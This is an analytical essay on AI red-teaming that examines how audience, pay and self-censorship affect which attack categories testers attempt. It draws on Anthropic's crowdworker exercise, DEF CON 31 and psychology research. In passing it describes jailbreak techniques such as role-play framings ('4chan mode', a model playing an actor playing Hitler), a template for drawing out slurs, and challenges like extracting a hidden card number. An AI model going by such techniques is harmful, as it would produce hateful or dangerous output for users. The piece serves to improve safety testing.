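# How self-censorship and social setting affect which attacks AI red teams try

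## What coverage means and how a tester's choices leave gaps

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its developers learn of a weakness before someone else exploits it. The US military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games, and computer security later borrowed it for people who try to break into a system to protect it. An attack on a chatbot is usually a message. The tester types a request that the system should refuse, or an innocent-looking one that might draw out something harmful, then reads the reply and tries again.

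*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who are salaried employees, workers at outside vendors or volunteers at public events. Companies also invite specialists. OpenAI asked more than 50 to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early exercise at the AI company Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Each tester wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted with the model for about four turns. At every turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the tester scored the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Reviewers later tagged a sample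 of the conversations by topic. Anthropic used the testers' choices between replies to train a second model to score harmfulness, then used that model to make its chatbots safer.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, lists several simpler responses in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024): a company can retrain the model, add filters that block certain requests or outputs, or plan further tests based on what it found. Companies occasionally delay or restrict a release.

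All of this depends on a tester having tried the attack. In Anthropic's exercise, the testers largely chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. These choices can depend on who will read the log, who pays the tester, and what the tester is unwilling to type. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly measures the effect of being watched by varying whether testers are observed and counting their attacks by category. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) points out that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work, which makes it hard to study from outside. The available research includes direct evidence from a few red teams, comparisons between exercises that differed in many ways at once, and psychology experiments on other tasks, from which one can only infer effects on red teaming.

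### Coverage, attempt share and success rate

An attack category is a class of harm or failure that an attack aims at, such as hate speech or help with fraud. Coverage is how fully and evenly the attempts spread over the categories that matter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) treats a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" as the main aim of red-teaming. It also discusses the criticism that in-house teams fall short of this aim, partly because they favour the developer's list of harms over the one users would draw up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cautions that who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds they run can all change which risks the exercise reaches.

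A category's attempt share is the fraction of all attempts that fall in it. Its success rate is the fraction of attempts in the category that produce the failure the tester sought. If a team makes 1,000 attempts and aims 50 of them at fraud, the attempt share for fraud is 5%. If 10 of those 50 get usable help with fraud, the success rate is 20%.

Success rates get most of the attention, but they are easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the one that looked most harmful, while the other sampled only one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measured different things.

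Even a sound success rate doesn't measure coverage, because a team can raise it by repeatedly attacking one known weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about contests between human and automated attackers. The automated attacker finds more vulnerabilities, faster and cheaper, but the contest can't show whether those are the harms the system will produce in use. The note also argues that omissions are systematic because they depend on whom the test's designers had in mind, so more testing of the same kind will tend to leave the same gaps.

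### Why a category stays empty

Suppose that the log of an exercise contains no attacks at all in some category. There are four possible explanations.

The category may have been out of scope, and an exercise can't show that a harm is absent if nobody was told to look for it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and finds instructions ranging from an open invitation to find any harmful behaviour to a single named risk. The researchers also ran simulations in which an AI attacker followed differently worded instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Human testers may respond differently, but the conclusion that coverage is largely "a design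 decision" doesn't depend on the exact figures.

An attack may also be missing from a dataset because no tester thought of it. Anthropic's staff found that they could get harmful output by asking one model to play a malevolent character, a trick absent from the crowdworkers' dataset.

An attack may also go untried because none of the testers had the skill to carry it out. Anyone can ask a chatbot how to make methamphetamine, but judging the answer or asking the follow-up question that matters takes some knowledge of chemistry.

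Finally, a tester may think of an attack, be able to carry it out, and choose not to. Sometimes the reason is just money or time. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowdworkers on a time limit kept returning to areas where harmful output came easily, so harder areas may have gone entirely untested. Self-censorship is the narrower case in which the tester leaves out such an attack for fear of others' reactions, of penalties, or of the tester's own discomfort. An attack left out because the tester never thought of it or lacked the knowledge is a blind spot.

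Attacks that testers withhold need a different remedy from attacks they never think of. Hiding testers' names might free them to send attacks they already have in mind, but it won't help them think of new ones. Ofcom sensibly recommends a diverse team to limit blind spots, but that might do nothing for a tester who is worried about what the manager will think.

A log doesn't show whether testers never thought of an attack or thought of it and held back. The crowdworkers sent no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more domain experts might have produced such attacks, or that the instructions could have said they were welcome. The first suggestion assumes that testers lacked expertise and the second that they were unsure what was allowed, and the data don't show which is right. The description that each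 tester wrote beforehand doesn't help, since it exists only for attacks that went ahead. Finding out would require a list of ideas that testers considered and dropped, and even that might be incomplete, because someone who is ashamed to type an attack may also be ashamed to list it.

### Where an attack can drop out

According to Ofcom, the safety company ActiveFence had testers write prompts like a request for anti-Hindu propaganda in Bengali, in the idiom of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists.

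Coverage depends first on who is recruited, because someone on the team has to know the language and the idiom. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to social media companies, which began by asking their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. Those employees found some harms obvious and failed to recognise others. One alternative is open recruitment. The public exercise that Kennedy and colleagues ran with a US standards agency accepted any adult resident and enrolled 457 people.

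The tester then has to think of the attack. This can mean taking on the persona of a racist or a trafficker and planning as that person would. Someone who expects an audience may drop such a line of thought before it becomes a plan, though the evidence for this comes mainly from psychology.

Attempting an attack is a separate step from thinking of it. The tester must type it, perhaps under a company login with a colleague from the targeted group at the next desk. Testers can feel pressure to hold back even without a formal rule. Interviews with practitioners in *Organization Matters* (2025) indicate that when red-teaming comes at the end of development, when any finding means costly rework, implicit limits form on what testers can challenge. A tester might also send a milder version of the attack, in which case the log shows an attempt in that category, but a weak one.

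Most first attempts fail, so what a tester finds depends heavily on whether they persist after a refusal. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants probed models for bias related to their own identities. Most stalled at first and improved markedly once they had produced one harmful output. A tester who gives up before that first success records only failed attacks, which makes the model look robust. Being observed probably makes giving up more tempting, since five attempts to elicit ethnic abuse look worse than one. Real attackers don't have this worry and may keep trying for hours.

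Last, the tester has to report the result, and has room for discretion because people disagree about what counts as success. When reviewers re-scored a sample of the Anthropic conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original tester was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A tester who expects an unwelcome reaction can score a borderline case down or not mention it. *Organization Matters* includes the line "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win."

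### The chance of finding at least one failure

Some arithmetic shows how much a neglected category costs. Write q for the attempt share of a category, s for its success rate and n for the total number of attempts in the exercise. A given attempt falls in the category and succeeds with probability qs, so it fails to reveal a weakness there with probability 1 − qs. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − qs)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure in the category is therefore

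1 − (1 − qs)^n.

Now take an exercise of 1,000 attempts and a model that gives way to 5% of attacks in the category. Everything then depends on the attempt share:

| Attempt share (q) | Expected attempts in the category | Chance of at least one failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 99% |
| 5% | 50 | 92% |
| 1% | 10 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% |

If 5% of the attempts fall in the weak category, the team has a 92% chance of finding the weakness. If testers avoid the category and its share falls to 0.5%, the team will probably miss the weakness, though the model is just as weak. Getting back to 92% by enlarging the exercise would take 10,000 attempts, while moving 45 of the original 1,000 attempts into the neglected category would do about as well. This is one argument for assigning topics, as *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) does by generating specific instructions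 for each tester.

Recruitment, thinking and attempting mainly affect q. Giving up early or softening the attack lowers s. Poor reporting loses failures that the team has already found.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the topic and outcome of one don't help predict those of the next. Real exercises violate this because a few people make most of the attempts. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much more skilled than others. Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts each. If every tester spends a twentieth of their attempts on the category, the chance of finding the 5% weakness is 92%, as before. If instead each tester has a one-in-twenty chance of being willing to try the category, and willing testers spend all 50 attempts on it, the average share is still 5%. But the team then has a 36% chance of including no willing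 tester, and the overall chance of finding the weakness drops to about 61%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for families of similar prompts. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. The correction fits attacks by the same person equally well. With 25 attempts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. When an expert sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the reply before it, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial.

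### When few failures look like safety

If testers make n attempts, put a share q of them into one category, and succeed at a rate s there, they will find nqs failures in that category on average. A low count can therefore mean that the model resists these attacks or that testers rarely tried them. For example, a category with 50 attempts and a 5% success rate yields 2.5 failures on average, as does one with 5 attempts and a 50% success rate. Ranking risks by the number of failures found would treat these categories as equal, even though the second has ten times the success rate.

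Zero is the most tempting number to misread. If 520 independent attempts produce no failure, then by Kaur's calculation one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.57%. The same calculation for 50 clean attempts gives a limit of about 6%, and for 5 clean attempts about 45%. A report that says "no failures found" in all three cases has told its readers very little. (A clean result can be strong evidence when enough attempts stand behind it. If the true rate is 1%, then 299 independent attempts are enough to hold the chance of a false all-clear below 5%.)

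CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people often take red-teaming as an assurance of safety, although it can prove only that a weakness exists, not that there are none. The error is worse when testers avoid a category of attack, because the public won't share their reluctance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a released model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its developers tried in testing. If an attack that the red team was too embarrassed to try succeeds 5% of the time, a hundred attempts by users are over 99% likely to produce at least one failure.

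In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues propose that reports name the significant risk areas the team knowingly left untested. This would include whatever the organisers ruled out of scope, but not a category that individual testers quietly avoided, because the organisers may not know about it unless they count the attempts in each category as well as the failures.

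## How being watched changes what people say and invent

A tester who attacks a chatbot alone at home may still have an audience, because a manager or researcher can read the log later. In psychology, an audience effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being watched or expecting to be. Social desirability bias is the tendency to say or do what one expects others to approve of. Estimates of how much either affects red-teaming have to come from other tasks. Surveys on embarrassing subjects have produced the most data. Experiments on how people invent ideas for a judge are fewer and smaller, but the participants do something much closer to a tester's work.

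### What people admit to

Survey researchers can occasionally check answers against records. In the earliest US National Election Studies, the share of people who claimed to have voted was 10 to 15 percentage points too high. People tend to underreport illegal behaviour instead. Between 30% and 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use, according to earlier research that Blair, Coppock and Moor cite in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020).

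Tourangeau and Yan reviewed the evidence in *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007) and concluded that misreporting is common and "largely situational", depending on whether people have anything embarrassing to report and on the design of the survey. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer, or trouble with third parties who might find out. They admit to more illegal and embarrassing behaviour when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks the same questions. Since reticence depends so much on the situation, red-team organisers might be able to reduce it by changing the setting, as well as by looking for bolder testers.

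Blair and colleagues try to pin down which situations matter. In their account, a respondent distorts an answer only if four things are true:

- The respondent has some audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the government, or even the respondent's own conscience.
- The respondent believes that this audience can work out the answer, at least roughly.
- The respondent has a view about which answer the audience would prefer.
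- The respondent expects a different answer to carry a cost, which could be embarrassment, a fine or physical danger.

All four are beliefs about an audience, and they can be wrong. Respondents to the Afrobarometer, a large African survey, differed widely in who they thought had sponsored it. A tester who wrongly thinks that colleagues can see the log may hold back as much as one whose colleagues can see it. A promise of confidentiality doesn't make a tester less guarded if the tester doesn't believe it.

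Outsiders can also misjudge what a respondent is ashamed of. People in several countries conceal having sold their vote. One obvious reason is that it's illegal, but a researcher quoted by Blair and colleagues suggests that selling a vote also implies being poor enough to need the money. Similarly, a tester who leaves out a crude attack may be less worried about looking wicked than about looking unskilled.

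### How large the distortion is

To measure the bias, Blair and colleagues gathered 487 list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them without having to admit to the sensitive one. For 264 of these, they could compare the result with a direct question and had a prediction about whether people would overstate or understate the truth. The bias is the rate from the direct question minus the rate from the list, so a positive number means people overstate something when asked openly. The averages below include the corrections in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which changed several figures in the text but none of the conclusions.

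| Topic | Prediction | Experiments | Average bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | 21 | +14.2 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Understated | 13 | −8 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | 19 | −8.4 |
| Having voted | Overstated | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 9 | about +4 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | 12 | −1 |
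| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | 16 | −1.0 |

The bias is largest when a government that can imprison people might learn their answers. It reached 43 points in one experiment on support for authoritarian regimes. For voting, the average bias is uncertain enough that it could be zero, and Blair and colleagues conclude that bad memory probably explains much of the well-known overclaiming of voting.

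The results for prejudice are the most surprising, and they bear on red-teaming because one would expect a lot of reticence about hate speech. None of the three averages differs reliably from zero. Either people were candid about their prejudices, at least on the narrow questions in these surveys, or the list didn't make them feel safe enough to be candid there either. A list experiment is also typically about 14 times noisier than a direct question, and only 59 of the 264 were large enough to demonstrate a bias reliably. Blair and colleagues think they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points for most topics, but they could easily have missed smaller ones.

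The bias can also be small in percentage points even when many of the people with something to hide conceal it. The bias from underreporting is the share of people who have done something multiplied by the proportion of them who deny it. If 10% of voters have sold their vote and half of those deny it, the bias is only 5 points.

The same goes for attempt shares, which are often small to begin with. In the earlier example, testers make 1,000 attempts, 5% of them in a category where attacks succeed 5% of the time. If they withhold half of those attacks and try something else instead, the attempt share falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but the chance of finding the weakness falls from 92% to 71%.

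### Ideas invented for a judge

A survey respondent decides whether to reveal something that already exists, whereas a tester has to come up with the attack. The nearest well-studied task is brainstorming. Early experiments found that four people working separately usually produce more distinct ideas in total than four people working in a room together. This contradicted brainstorming's inventor, Alex Osborn, who claimed that people think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments in Germany to find out why groups produce fewer ideas. One possible cause they considered was fear of what others would think.

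In the experiment that tested this fear most directly, 36 male psychology students sat alone and spoke their ideas into a microphone for 15 minutes on each of two topics. A third of them faced a one-way mirror, and the experimenters told them that judges behind it would rate their ideas for quality and originality. Another third faced a video camera and expected the tape to be shown as a demonstration in social psychology classes. The rest had neither. Students without an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, and both other groups averaged about 26. This 45% drop is roughly 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect for social psychology, but it may well be an overestimate because the group without an audience had only 12 students.

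A red-team log is more like the camera than the judges, because nobody is watching at the time. Students who expected classmates to see a tape weeks later held back about as much as students who thought judges were listening live. Testers might therefore hold back as much when they expect a manager to read the log next month as when the manager is standing behind them.

Diehl and Stroebe also varied how uncomfortable the topics were. Half of the students worked on harmless topics, such as improving television. The other half had to argue for positions that they and most of their fellow students rejected, such as reducing the number of foreign "guest workers" in Germany. This is quite like red-teaming, where someone in charge asks for ideas that the participant finds objectionable. An audience cut output by 44% on the uncomfortable topics and by 45% on the harmless ones, although the researchers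 had expected it to matter only for the uncomfortable ones.

If red-teaming worked the same way, an audience would reduce the total number of attempts without changing each category's share. In the example of 1,000 attempts, cutting every category by 45% lowers the chance of finding the weakness from 92% to 75%. The chance falls much further, to 22%, if testers avoid the weak category and its share drops to 0.5%.

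That may be too optimistic, because the experimenters assigned each student one kind of topic. A tester free to choose can drift from an uncomfortable category to a safe one, which wouldn't show up in an experiment with assigned topics. Diehl and Stroebe also counted ideas without sorting them by how offensive they were, so the students may have kept their mild proposals and dropped the harsh ones.

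In an earlier experiment, Maginn and Harris (1980) also told people that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating them, but these people produced about as many ideas as people without judges. The conflict between this result and Diehl and Stroebe's remains unexplained. Diehl and Stroebe first suspected that the earlier experiment found no effect because its topics were trivial or familiar, such as what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb, but their own students held back on harmless topics too.

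Another of the four experiments suggests that the fear depends on being singled out. It involved 64 students, who worked either alone or in groups of four. Some expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, while others expected them to pool four people's ideas and assess the total. Among students who worked alone and expected a personal assessment, the combined output of four people averaged 102 ideas without an audience and 66 with one. Among those who worked alone but expected pooling, the averages were 82 and 78. Each average comes from just two sets of four students, so this is only weak evidence.

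Groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because members have to wait while others speak. Four students in a room produced 56 ideas, against 106 for four students working alone. The researchers then put students in separate rooms and let them speak only when a set of lights showed that nobody else was talking. Output fell to 46 ideas, even though the students couldn't hear one another and so couldn't have been inhibited by anyone's reaction. If four colleagues around one keyboard produce fewer attacks than four people working separately, they aren't necessarily intimidating each other.

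The make-up of a group may still matter. In a study by Collaros and Anderson (1969), people produced the fewest ideas when they believed that everyone else in the group had brainstorming experience, and they reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suggest instead that people with expert colleagues may decide their own ideas aren't needed. A novice on a red team full of security specialists could hold back for either reason.

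### Inventing harm on request

Brainstorming studies use mild topics compared with a request for a convincing scam. Research on malevolent creativity, which is inventing original ways to harm others, is closer to red teaming. In a typical test, participants read about unfair treatment, such as a neighbour who promises to pay for help with a renovation and then refuses, and have a few minutes to think of creative revenge.

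Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain*, gave six of these scenarios to 368 Romanian men and asked for one idea each time. The men were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, police officers who worked in or around it, and members of the public. Although the instructions explained that the revenge was hypothetical, 22.6% of the men offered no harmful ideas. Some wrote that they would never do such a thing, and others proposed talking to the wrongdoer. On average, the men gave a harmful idea in only 44% of the scenarios. The rate was 42% for prisoners, 47% for police officers and 43% for the public, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

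So even when people are clearly asked for harmful ideas and assured that nobody will act on them, many are unwilling or unable to supply any. The study's scoring treats a flat refusal and a peaceful solution alike, so its results, like a red-team log, can't distinguish unwillingness from inability. The researchers also didn't vary who would read the answers, so nobody knows how many people refused because of how they would look to a reader.

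Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025), in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, describe people who sidestepped the task in more inventive ways. One participant redefined the neighbour problem as a failure to get the agreement in writing, and others decided the unpaid work could count as a good deed. A tester could soften an attack in the same way, by turning an assignment on fraud into polite questions about fraud prevention.

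The situation affects the harmful ideas people come up with, as well as what they admit. In two laboratory experiments in *Creativity for Deliberate Harm* (2018), cues in the situation predicted harmful ideas even after accounting for personality and cognitive ability. In an older experiment by Clark and James (1999), students did a small task for lottery tickets, and the researchers then withheld the tickets from half of them. Those students then produced more harmful ideas in other tasks.

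*The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* (2025) found that the same 217 students produced more harmful ideas about provoking problems, such as a hostile manager or a noisy roommate, than about neutral ones, such as how to tell a friend that dinner tastes bad. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the provoking problems always came first and asked for solutions, while the neutral ones asked for different ways to phrase a remark.

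All of these studies give participants a grievance, which makes harm feel deserved. Red-teamers usually have none, so they may find it harder to write a message that would trick a pensioner out of her savings than to think up revenge on a bad neighbour.

### When the audience wants the attack

Expecting to be assessed can also lead people to produce more ideas. In another of their experiments, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and guest workers. They told some boys to expect individual assessment and others to expect their ideas to be pooled and assessed together. Among those who worked alone, four boys who expected individual assessment produced 84 ideas in total, compared with 65 for four who expected pooling. That is an increase of about 30%, whereas the judges behind the mirror reduced output by almost half.

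Diehl and Stroebe explain the difference by what people thought the evaluator wanted. The boys had learned from the brainstorming rules that more ideas were better, so a boy who expected a personal score had a reason to keep talking. The students' judges were rating quality, which gave the students a reason to drop ideas that seemed weak.

What counts as acceptable also depends on the audience. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. A crowd of hackers might cheer when a tester gets a chatbot to produce something vile, while the tester's employer might question why the tester typed such a prompt on a company account. Whether observation reduces shocking attacks therefore depends on who is observing and what the tester thinks they like.

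There is some evidence that people look more favourably on harmful acts when they are inventive. In a pilot study reported by Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 21 people rated 46 pairs of aggressive acts. One act in each pair was ordinary, such as stealing a roommate's diary for blackmail, and the other was an inventive version, such as using a fake therapy chatbot to extract the roommate's secrets. The raters saw no difference in how much physical or mental harm the two would do, but they found the inventive acts much funnier, approved of them somewhat more, and were far more inclined to share them on social media. The sample is too small to settle much, and a larger study is under way. If the result holds, an audience of fellow testers would favour inventive attacks over ordinary ones, even though many real users will try the ordinary ones.

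People also differ in how they respond to the same audience. The review includes a survey of 160 people who had invented acts of revenge and then rated what would make them carry them out. Having witnesses was one of the weakest motives overall, but it appealed more to people who scored high on aggression or narcissism, though the correlations were small (about 0.2).

Group loyalty may also affect what people invent. *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism* tested whether attachment to one's own group leads people to invent ways to harm outsiders, and found partial support among 307 students. Red teamers might therefore find it easier to write attacks on distant groups than on their own nationality or profession, but nobody seems to have tested this.

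An encouraging audience can distort coverage just as a disapproving one can, because attempt shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose that a tester knows the boss is worried about bioweapons and spends the whole afternoon on them. Every other category loses attempts, although the tester hasn't suppressed a single idea. The surveys offer a loose parallel. Across all topics, people overstated the things they were expected to overstate by about 12 points on average, and understated the things they were expected to understate by only 3.5. (Almost a third of the experiments on overstatement concerned authoritarian regimes, which pulls the first figure up.)

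### Testers who have orders to misbehave

The survey percentages don't carry over to red-teaming. Someone who admits to drug use reveals something personal, whereas a tester who asks for bomb-making instructions is doing a job, and everyone who reads the log should know it. In terms of the four conditions, the instruction to attack changes the tester's belief about what the audience prefers, which probably removes much of the embarrassment.

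Permission probably doesn't remove all self-censorship. Diehl and Stroebe's students also had permission, since the rules welcomed wild ideas and banned criticism, but an audience still reduced the number of ideas they produced by almost half. The Romanian men had explicit instructions to be harmful, but more than a fifth never were.

Permission also tends to be general, so a tester can be certain that the company wants attacks but unsure whether it wants a particular one, such as a sexual scenario or an insult to a colleague's religion. This could explain why, in Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, output fell no more on the uncomfortable topics than on the harmless ones. The experimenter had just asked for ideas about reducing the number of guest workers, so the students had no reason to doubt that such ideas were wanted. Testers who choose their own topics, as they largely did in Anthropic's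 early exercise, have to guess what is wanted. If they guess cautiously, having an audience will lower the share of attempts in the doubtful categories, which is worse than a general loss of output.

A tester may also worry that readers will take an inventive attack as a sign of bad character. The evidence is against this inference. Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas asked two groups of participants whether they would carry out the revenge they had just invented. Only 18.7% of 107 people in one group and 7.1% of 79 in the other said yes, and in the larger group those who said no had scored higher on the creativity test. A tester may still worry, though, if they expect a colleague to make this mistake.

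It is harder to infer the size of the effect on red teams from these experiments than to infer that it exists. The students faced an audience for half an hour and had little to lose. An employee's audience may decide on their next promotion, which should increase the pressure. But an employee who writes attacks every day for months may stop noticing that anyone is reading, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people get used to being watched.

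Asking testers whether being watched affects them may not help much. In an experiment by Diehl and Stroebe that used a mirror and a camera, students with an audience produced little more than half as many ideas as those without one, but reported no more unease on a questionnaire afterwards.

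## What testers attempted in different settings

The psychology experiments suggest that an audience could change what red teams try. A few organisers of real exercises have published enough from their logs to compare what crowdworkers tried at their own computers with what conference visitors tried in a crowded room. The models in these exercises date from 2021 to 2024, so the logs are more useful for studying what people chose to attempt than for estimating how often attacks would succeed on current systems.

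The testers in these exercises tried very different things. But the exercises also differed in their tasks, time limits, testers, pay and models, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of an audience.

### Crowdworkers who chose their own topics

Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers, all based in the United States, made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli and colleagues gave them a short list of example topics but let them choose their own, asking only that they avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on different topics. The testers worked remotely, but they had reason to expect readers, because the instructions said that the data would be used for research and that Anthropic might publish the transcripts without names.

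To find out what the attacks were about, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 of them, half against each of two models. Three reviewers read each conversation and could attach up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse.

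Even if self-censorship affects hate speech most, the instructions and pay both encouraged testers to attempt it. The instructions asked them to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which more or less names hate speech as a target. Most testers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long it took, which rewarded speed. Some settled on a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and produced attack after attack by changing X and Y. A category can therefore have a large share of attempts because its attacks are easy to mass-produce.

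The rare tags, such as child abuse and self-harm, are harder to interpret. Many people would rather not write about such distressing subjects, but these subjects are also much narrower than "discrimination and injustice", so one would expect fewer attacks on them anyway. The tag "other" was also common, which suggests that the list of 20 tags didn't cover much of what people tried.

Crowdworkers seem to have missed some attacks because they didn't think of them, rather than because they censored themselves. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain why they didn't request malicious code, since people willing to ask for racial insults could presumably have asked for a Python script. It doesn't explain the lack of role-play attacks either. Staff found these attacks, for example by telling a model to enter "4chan mode" (after an internet forum known for offensive posts). Working under their employer's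 supervision should have made them more cautious than the crowdworkers, but they knew the models better. Ganguli and colleagues also mention the specialists who tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Their findings included copyright and trademark problems, which were missing from the crowdworkers' attacks.

### Set challenges in a crowded room

The largest public exercise of the period took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants. They used 156 laptops and had 50 minutes each to complete as many of 21 set challenges as they could. The software showed the challenges in random order, and participants earned points for each success that the judges accepted. The top three each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. The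 director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy came to watch and try the challenges.

CyberScoop's on-site report, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, describes a mix of security experts and novices who could choose which challenges to attempt and whose scores appeared on a leaderboard. Some were plainly happy to have an audience. A 24-year-old doctoral student told the reporter, under his own name, that he had got a model to write a love song to the Holocaust by asking it to play an actor playing Hitler in a musical. An 11-year-old said he was "really proud" of having broken "like, probably seven AI". These accounts fit the idea that a crowd of hackers can encourage shocking attacks, though people who talk to reporters aren't a random sample.

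The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the number of conversations for every challenge. These counts are the best available record of what people choose from a fixed list when others are around. The table shows the most and least popular challenges, and some others relevant to offensiveness or difficulty.

| Challenge | What the model had to do | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
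| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| Bad maths | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| Surveillance | Explain how to spy on someone secretly | 1,114 | 6.4% |
| Geographic misinformation | Vouch for a made-up place | 1,069 | 6.1% |
| Demographic negative biases | Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 4.4% |
| Demographic stereotypes | Make a false statement based on a stereotype | 720 | 4.1% |
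| Human rights violations | Excuse abuses such as honour killings | 529 | 3.0% |
| Multilingual inconsistencies | Do something harmful in another language that it won't do in English | 414 | 2.4% |
| Overcorrection | Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 1.1% |

(Some of the averages in the slides don't match their totals, but the counts for the 21 challenges do add up to the stated 17,469 conversations.)

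The challenges averaged about 832 conversations each, with a median of 678. Offensive subject matter doesn't seem to have deterred participants much. The two challenges about demeaning demographic groups were both a little above the median, and the surveillance challenge was well above it. The human rights challenge was below the median, but the least popular was overcorrection, which is more tedious than shocking because the tester has to collect and compare two sets of answers. CyberScoop reports that the organisers rated geographic misinformation as suitable for beginners and multilingual inconsistencies for experts, and the beginner challenge drew more than twice as many conversations as the expert one. With only 50 minutes and points at stake, participants seem to have mostly chosen challenges that looked quick.

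Conversation counts are weaker evidence than a count of testers would be. A challenge can collect many conversations because many people try it or because a few people keep failing at it, and the slides don't show which happened. A few squeamish participants could also have skipped the human rights challenge without anyone noticing.

### The same measure for three exercises

Tags and challenge titles can't be compared directly. Weidinger and colleagues put several datasets on a common scale. They took random samples of up to 4,000 dialogues from Anthropic's exercise, DEF CON 31 and their own STAR exercise at Google DeepMind, which gave each tester a specific assignment. They added a sample of ordinary conversations from 2023 that users of a company's chatbot had flagged because the model did something undesirable.

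Software converted each dialogue into a list of numbers representing its meaning, placed similar dialogues near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Two reviewers labelled each cluster, and a third helped settle disagreements. A cluster's rough attempt share is its number of dialogues divided by the total for the exercise. The table covers half the clusters.

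| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON 31 | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Demographic hate | 9.2% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Crime, malicious use | 15.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Drugs and explosives | 9.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
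| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Maths | 0.2% | 9.2% | under 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Image analysis, software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Refusals, AI training | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% | 11.0% |

The difference in the first row looks like an audience effect. Crowdworkers at their own computers produced sexually explicit writing in 613 of 3,767 dialogues (16%), whereas people in a crowded room did so in 74 of 3,883 (2%). The gap is even larger for requests for help with malicious acts, with 797 from the crowdworkers and 35 from the people in the room.

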